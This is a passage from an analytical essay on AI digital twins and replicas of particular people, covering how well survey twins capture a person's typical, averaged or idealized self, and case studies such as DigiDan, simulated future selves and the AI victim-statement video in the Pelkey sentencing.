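| Perfect copy of the averaged self | 0.62 | √0.388 |

The 0.053 is the share of the variance in people's differences from the average that the twins' answers predicted. A typical-self copy predicts a person's answers less well than an averaged-self copy because its answers vary randomly, as they should. Asking every question twice distinguishes a good typical-self copy from a poor averaged-self one. The typical-self copy should disagree with its earlier answers about as much as the person does with theirs, while the averaged-self copy should repeat its answers.

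By this standard, the twins that Ahn and colleagues analysed aren't close to either version. Their answers mostly reflect what is common across people, rather than what is stable about one person across days, which an averaged self would keep. They look like averaged selves because they hardly vary from one run to the next at the usual settings.

If a bad day lowered all of someone's answers, their average would shift from one session to the next. Such shifts made up only 1.3 of the 38.8 percentage points of noise. A bad day could still raise some answers and lower others, but that effect would be mixed with careless clicks in the remaining 37.5 points.

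### Why the twins miss what is stable

The twins recovered much more of the question-specific signal when their data covered the subject. They recovered 13.4 of 55.7 percentage points on ten questions about support for particular policies, but 0.4 of 49.7 points on 29 questions outside that task.

Missing data explains only part of the twins' weak predictions. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a regression to the same personal records, trained on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It predicted 15.4% of the variance in people's differences from the average, about three times as much as the twins did. The records therefore contain more information about each person than the language model used, although even the regression predicted only a quarter of the stable variance.

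In the data from the 19 new studies, training the model further on human answers widened the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the question-specific signal they recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. After the training, the twins disagreed with one another almost as much as people do, but their disagreements matched those between their originals less often than before.

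A statistical correction has worked better. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built twins of 500 people who had rated films, and tried to predict each person's rating of a film from their ratings of other films. The twins' predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.35, or 0.41 when the prompt included the person's ratings of the other test films. The correlation rose to 0.52 when the researchers used the twins only to learn how ratings of different films are related, and applied that pattern to the person's real ratings. Like a regression model of a judge, the method predicts a person's tendencies without their daily variation. A builder would also have to collect the original's real answers to related questions.

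### Whether an overly rational twin is an idealized self

A copy that knows more than its original and makes fewer reasoning errors sounds like an idealized self. Toubia and colleagues ask whether we should see digital twins as "improved" humans. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of them as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans", perhaps more useful as advisors than as copies.

This description is fair for plain facts. But anyone's idealized self would know that there are 54 African countries in the United Nations, so a copy's correct answer comes from the model and doesn't depend on the original.

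The view that a twin is an idealized version of its original is less convincing when more than one answer is rational. Toubia and colleagues included a test of the independence axiom, in which people choose between a safer option and a riskier one with a larger reward. People were divided, and their choices changed with the form of the question in a way that violates the axiom. Every twin chose the safer option in both forms, which is consistent, but always choosing the riskier option would be consistent too. Some of the 2,058 people presumably like taking risks, and correcting their reasoning wouldn't necessarily make them cautious. The twins' caution seems to come from the model rather than from the people they copy.

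The economic games raise a similar problem. Park and colleagues counted a choice as rational if it earned the player the most money, but a generous person with full information and perfect logic might still give money away. When they trained another model on human answers, its twins erred in the opposite direction, contributing more than people did. If a twin's generosity depends on how engineers trained the model, it is a poor guide to how generous the original would be on reflection.

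If fully rational people would converge, as Michael Smith argues, we should expect their idealized selves to look alike. But twins built from different models would then have to converge too, and the models that Zhang and Ma tested showed different biases. An idealized self also shouldn't show the default effect only in famous experiments.

The more basic difficulty is that an idealization procedure, such as Brandt's or Yudkowsky's, has to start from the actual person. A twin that recovers a tenth of what is stable and specific in someone's answers lacks most of that starting point, so its reasoning mostly improves someone else, probably someone like a well-informed and rather polite average American.

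An experiment could show whether any of the twins' improvement reflects what their originals would say on reflection. On the vaccine question, 45.1% of people refused the first time and 44.8% when they answered again, so repeating the question didn't bring them closer to their twins. But nobody had explained the two risks to them in between, and an experimenter could do that and see who changes their mind. If nearly everyone then accepted the vaccine, the twins' answer would look like an idealized one, though a model with no personal information could have given it too. If a third of the refusers still refused, a copy of their idealized selves should be able to predict which ones.

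### Attempts to restore errors, moods and tiredness

The simplest way to make twins less uniform is to raise the setting that controls how randomly the model answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that with this and similar remedies, one model's simulated people gave answers only 33 to 59% as reliable on a retest as real people's. The simulated public therefore appeared to change its opinions about twice as much as the real one. A copy of a person's typical self needs some variation, but this is too much, and it isn't tied to the person's bad days.

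Another approach is to instruct the model to make human errors. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that a model prompted this way retrieves examples of biased answers from its training data instead of reasoning under human limits. A builder who cares only about the answers might not mind, as long as they match the original person's. But the difference between retrieval and reasoning under limits should appear when those limits change, since people make different mistakes when they have more to keep in mind.

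In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like humans reproduced people's biases accurately, but in most cases failed to match how mental load changed those biases. Mental load isn't the same as tiredness, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get a tired copy of a person by asking a model for one.

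Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, attribute the problem to the use of a fixed profile, which stays the same whether the simulated person is at work or at dinner with friends. They offer a proof, under two assumptions, that no fixed profile can reproduce how a particular person responds to particular situations. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, because a profile could in principle include a description of how the person changes, such as "becomes curt when tired".

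Their alternative gives each simulated person several identities, such as parent or employee, and lets the situation select one. This made the variation in behaviour across situations more like that of real people. But almost none of the variation was specific to each person in any system they tested, including their own. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) similarly uses a theory from personality psychology to separate lasting dispositions from what a situation activates. Both designs concern the situation more than the person's state in it, such as whether an employee is exhausted or well rested.

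Giving a twin the survey date doesn't recover the person's state at the time either. Zhang and Ma gave twins the dates of surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic, along with news from the time. The models usually recognized the period, but their predictions of people's answers hardly improved. Someone's answers in the first weeks of the pandemic may have depended on what that person feared then, which a model can't learn from a date.

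In August 2026, *Innovating with Generative AI* concluded that no current intervention restores the irrational patterns missing from digital twins. Part of the obstacle is a lack of data. Twin-2K-500 includes questionnaires on anxiety and depression but doesn't record how each person had slept before each session. To train or test a twin that gets tired, a builder would need the same person's answers to comparable questions from many rested and many tired sessions. The twin would then have to predict which answers change, and in which direction, more accurately than a forecast based on how tiredness affects people in general.

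## Case studies of copies of particular people

Someone who wants a copy of one particular person usually has to use whatever records exist, whereas survey researchers give every participant the same questionnaire. The records and the purpose of the copy both influence which version of the person it resembles, often without anyone choosing that version.

### DigiDan

DigiDan, a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is probably the best-tested copy of a single thinker. As *DigiDan's "Mistake"* describes, Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby, David Schwitzgebel and Eric Schwitzgebel further trained GPT-3, an early language model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett, then still alive, ten philosophical questions, and asked DigiDan each one four times. For each question, 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from among the model's four.

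The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The team had expected them to do better. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants could barely tell the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

One of the questions was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose an answer in which DigiDan said that some existing robots already have them, such as those Rodney Brooks built at MIT. Dennett's own answer was that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts chose it, as many as we would expect from random guessing. On the other nine questions, the experts must have picked Dennett's answer about 54% of the time.

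With so few experts, the gap between 11 and 5 could be due to chance, but Schwitzgebel has a plausible explanation. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was famous for the view that something has beliefs if we can predict its actions well by assuming that it has them and behaves rationally. He explicitly included chess machines. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but those writings are a small part of his work.

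Whether DigiDan's answer was wrong depends on which Dennett it was supposed to copy. The answer was a poor prediction of what Dennett would say that year but a good summary of what he had held for most of his career. Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot or an average of a person's output over time. An average over decades differs from the averaged self because it includes changes of mind, which don't cancel out as day-to-day variation does. Dennett's earlier view takes up more pages, and the experts had read those pages too, so a model that copied the late Dennett more accurately might have done worse in their test.

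The two answers may also conflict less than they seem. Dennett objected to machines that can't act on what they store, and Brooks's robots did move around and act. Perhaps Dennett still held much of his old theory and thought that chatbots didn't meet its standard, although it would then be hard to explain why a chess machine had met it.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested giving more weight to recent writing. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that relying heavily on a small body of text can produce strange or unstable results. If 20 of the 269 articles dated from after the change of mind, a builder would have to count each one about 12 times as heavily as an earlier article to give them half of the total weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the collection would be worth about 74 equally weighted articles. The model would be more up to date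 about robots but would have less evidence about everything else.

Dennett's change of mind also offers an unusual way to test predictions about long reflection, because he reflected for several decades and published the results. Schwitzgebel thinks that a DigiDan that could build its own tools for thinking and was allowed to develop might have reached Dennett's late conclusion by itself. A builder could train a model on Dennett's work up to 1990, let it reflect, and compare its conclusions with his later ones. The underlying model's training data would have to exclude later text by or about Dennett, or the model could just repeat what he went on to say. A question about robot belief has so few possible answers that the model could match Dennett by chance, so the builder would need many questions on which he changed his mind, and some on which he didn't.

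### What published writing leaves out

Even a copy of a person from the right period is based on edited work. Authors cut weak arguments, correct mistakes and throw away what they wrote on bad days. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in 1963 that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking that led to them by presenting the work as an orderly path from observations to conclusions.

The best evidence of such filtering comes from Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits (2014), who followed 221 social science experiments that had all passed the same review before they began. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, so most of the filtering happened before they submitted their work to a journal. A copy trained on one researcher's papers would learn from a record in which that researcher's ideas nearly always succeed, and might be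 too optimistic about new ones.

These figures don't show how much editing changes the work that does get published. To measure that, a builder would need the original's drafts. Suppose, as before, that the reviewer of safety papers lists 68% of a paper's errors in the first draft of a report. The reviewer then rereads the paper on another day, a colleague adds comments, and the finished report lists 85% of them. A copy trained on finished reports has 85% as its target, a level the reviewer didn't reach on any one day and reached partly through the colleague's comments. The extra time and second opinion were a small idealization procedure that really took place, so this modest kind of idealized self is easier to check than most, provided the builder has kept both the drafts and the reports.

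A copy may fall well short of that target, because training on finished reports teaches it what they look like without making it reread anything. DigiDan was trained on edited, published work that left out Dennett's bad days, but it still gave some bad answers. Schwitzgebel also found that it captured Dennett's ideas better than the wit of his prose.

This kind of filtering is less of a problem if people want the copy as a legacy. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, compare replicas with the books, music and art that people leave behind so that their ideas outlive them. Someone who spent years deciding what to publish might be dismayed if a copy learned from their drafts.

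### Copies of living writers

A living person can correct their own copy. In *The Copy and the Guru* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik recalls deciding to build a digital version of himself about two months after first using ChatGPT, though he says he meant his writing and work rather than himself. He planned to let readers ask OmBot for his opinion on new technology, and to keep feeding it his latest views and interviews. He couldn't make the idea work until OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, appeared.

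Regular updates would help OmBot avoid DigiDan's problem, since it would have Malik's current opinions as well as his old ones. But Malik would still choose what to give it, and he would probably never include an opinion that he held for a week and was glad not to have published.

Eric Schwitzgebel also has a copy, e-Schwitz, built by his student Bhavya Sharma. Sharma argues that replicas have to trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote what the person has already written, while one with too much freedom sounds like anybody. Sharma compares the problem to recommending restaurants. If someone likes Mexican and Indian food, a cautious system recommends more of the same, while a bolder one might suggest a Thai place that people with similar tastes rate highly.

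The cautious setting keeps a copy close to what the person has said, and the bolder one lets it guess what they would say next. Schwitzgebel adds that if a replica's speculations shape its later answers, it might develop as a person does. It could then diverge from the original. With a living philosopher, anyone can check for divergence by asking both the same new questions every few months, as long as the philosopher answers before reading the copy's reply.

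### Simulated later selves

Some copies are meant to resemble a person's future self. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 92 people talked to an AI for about seven minutes. For three of the four groups, the AI played the participant 30 years later, using a life story the system generated from information the participant had given. One group texted with this older self, another heard its voice, and a third saw a talking avatar with an aged version of their own face. The fourth group talked to a neutral voice chatbot.

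All three kinds of older self strengthened participants' sense of connection to their future selves, compared with the neutral chatbot. They also increased motivation and hope. The avatar made the future somewhat more vivid, but the differences between the three formats weren't statistically significant. The persuasiveness of the conversation mattered more than the format, and participants' ratings of it correlated at 0.39 with their sense of connection.

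These results don't show that the older selves were accurate, which the study did not set out to test. An invented older self with a pleasant life might score as well as a correct forecast, or better. The participants' own expectations are also a doubtful guide to their future selves. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 and found that people of all ages reported having changed a lot in the past decade but expected to change relatively little in the next. A later self built from people's expectations may therefore be too much like the present one. One built from their hopes is closer to the aspirational self that some advisor designs use.

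Such a copy can still be useful. Albrecht and colleagues cite earlier work in which bank customers who saw an aged version of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. Saving for retirement may be a good idea whatever kind of person one becomes. It would be riskier to choose a career because a simulated later self was glad to have chosen it, since the system would have generated that gladness along with the rest of the simulated life.

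### Copies for different purposes

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, observe that companies increasingly market personalized language models as faithful copies of a person's identity, personality and values. A buyer could reasonably ask which parts of the person the model copies. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, expect that one general-purpose copy per person won't be enough, partly because a copy that knew everything would be a security risk. They describe four types of copy that might survive someone's death.

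| Type | Who might run or use it | What it mainly needs | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family heirloom | Relatives and close friends | Personality and personal memories | Topics unsuitable for a particular relative |
| Public legacy | An estate or foundation, for the public | Public persona and views on the person's speciality | Private memories and secrets |
| Research archive | A university or library, for historians | Detailed memories of a life or period | Often, the side of themselves the person preferred to show |
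| Project surrogate | Colleagues or an employer | Relevant skills, knowledge and values | Intimate memories |

These types of copy show different sides of a person and seem to call for different versions. A historian would want the bad weeks included, because they are part of what happened. An employer running a project surrogate would prefer the best-day self. A family might be happy with neither version if the person was often short-tempered and did their best work while ignoring everyone at home.

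D'Alessandro and colleagues also point out that some copies should keep changing and others shouldn't. Someone widowed young might want a partner's copy to grow older with them. After twenty years, both the surviving partner's wishes and the original's character would have shaped the copy, and nobody could check what the original would have become.

### The statement of Chris Pelkey

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Chris Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI version of him addressed the court.

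Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the entire script. *After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025) reports that Wales had been making notes for her own statement for two years but got stuck when she sat down to write it. She hadn't forgiven Horcasitas and felt sure her brother would have. Her husband and a business partner made the video using several AI tools, a clip of about four and a half minutes, the photo from Pelkey's funeral and her script. They trimmed his beard, which was causing technical problems, and removed the sunglasses from his hat.

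The software imitated only Pelkey's face and voice. His sister predicted what he would say, so the case shows how someone chooses a version of a person without a model of that person's mind.

The figure in the video introduced itself as a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It thanked the people who had written statements or come to the hearing, then told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life and that it believed in forgiveness. The judge, Todd Lang, responded, "I loved that AI." He also said the forgiveness reflected the character he had heard about that day, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*.

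That match is weaker evidence than it seems. Before writing the script, Wales had collected 48 statements from people who knew her brother, and the other speakers at the hearing were there to support him. The judge was therefore comparing her portrayal of Pelkey with descriptions from much the same circle of people.

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the longest term available and more than the prosecutors had requested. In September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales believed her brother would have said these things, the two were close, and the script was consistent with a statement that Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read in court. Only the last reason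 involved comparing the script with Pelkey's own words.

The judges objected that the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice and opinions. The introduction didn't solve this, because the figure also called the video a true representation of who he was. The judges didn't object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing. Everyone would then hear it as a sister's belief about her brother. Someone who builds an emulation could similarly keep its answers distinct from the original's own words by presenting them as forecasts of what the original would say and naming whoever made them.

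Wales seems to have tried hard to be accurate. She told an interviewer that it was important not to make her brother say what she was feeling, and the script expresses a forgiveness she didn't share. But she also told Gault that she meant to sway the judge, and her lawyer had advised her to humanize Pelkey. A statement written for that purpose was unlikely to include his less generous days. According to ABA Journal, Pelkey had got out of his vehicle at a stoplight and approached Horcasitas before the shooting. A copy of his typical self would presumably have been angry at times as well as forgiving.

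Even a complete record of Pelkey's life might not have settled what the copy should say. He may have forgiven many people, but he never had to decide whether to forgive someone for killing him.

### What relatives recognize

Wales told a television station that friends and family agreed the video was "a true representation" of how Pelkey would have thought about the sentencing, according to Good Morning America. People who knew someone for decades have evidence that the builder of a copy can't collect. But psychologists have found that people's judgments about who someone really is tend to lean one way.

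In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people whether various behaviours reflected a person's true self, the person "deep inside". Participants were more likely to say so when they considered the behaviour morally good than when they considered it bad. Because their judgments depended on their own values, people with different moral views could disagree about the same person's true self. In another experiment, the tendency held whether the behaviour came from the person's beliefs or feelings.

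Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied the related question of which changes make someone seem like a different person. *The Essential Moral Self* (2014) found that people thought changes in moral traits mattered more than changes in memory, perception or taste. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), they surveyed relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis or frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral behaviour. Moral changes were the main reason relatives felt that a patient was no longer the same person, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

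The dementia study is the most relevant to copies, because the judges were relatives of real people. It suggests that a family might accept a kind copy that got many memories wrong and reject one that accurately reproduced the original's spite. Pelkey's family may have been right about him, but they would probably have found a forgiving copy more convincing than an angry one even if he had been equally likely to react either way.

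A copy that seems right to relatives may therefore be closer to a morally improved version of the original than to the typical self. The improvement follows the relatives' values, so the copy may not be the idealized self that the original would have reached. A devout sister and a secular friend could each find the other's preferred copy unconvincing. Dennett's experts may have made a similar mistake for a different reason, preferring the view they knew best to the one he held at the time.

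A builder can reduce the problem by asking relatives a narrower question than whether the copy is really the person. The builder shows them two answers, one from the original and one from the copy, and asks which the original gave. The original's answer should be the kinder one in half of the pairs. Suppose relatives identify it 70% of the time when it is kinder and 40% when it is harsher. They are then right in 55% of cases, only slightly better than guessing, and they choose the kinder answer in 65%. If the builder had used only pairs in which the original's answer was kinder, the same relatives would have seemed to be good judges.

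The test requires real answers that the relatives don't already know. A living person can supply new ones, but for someone who has died, the builder would have to find letters or messages the relatives have never read and keep them out of the copy's training data.
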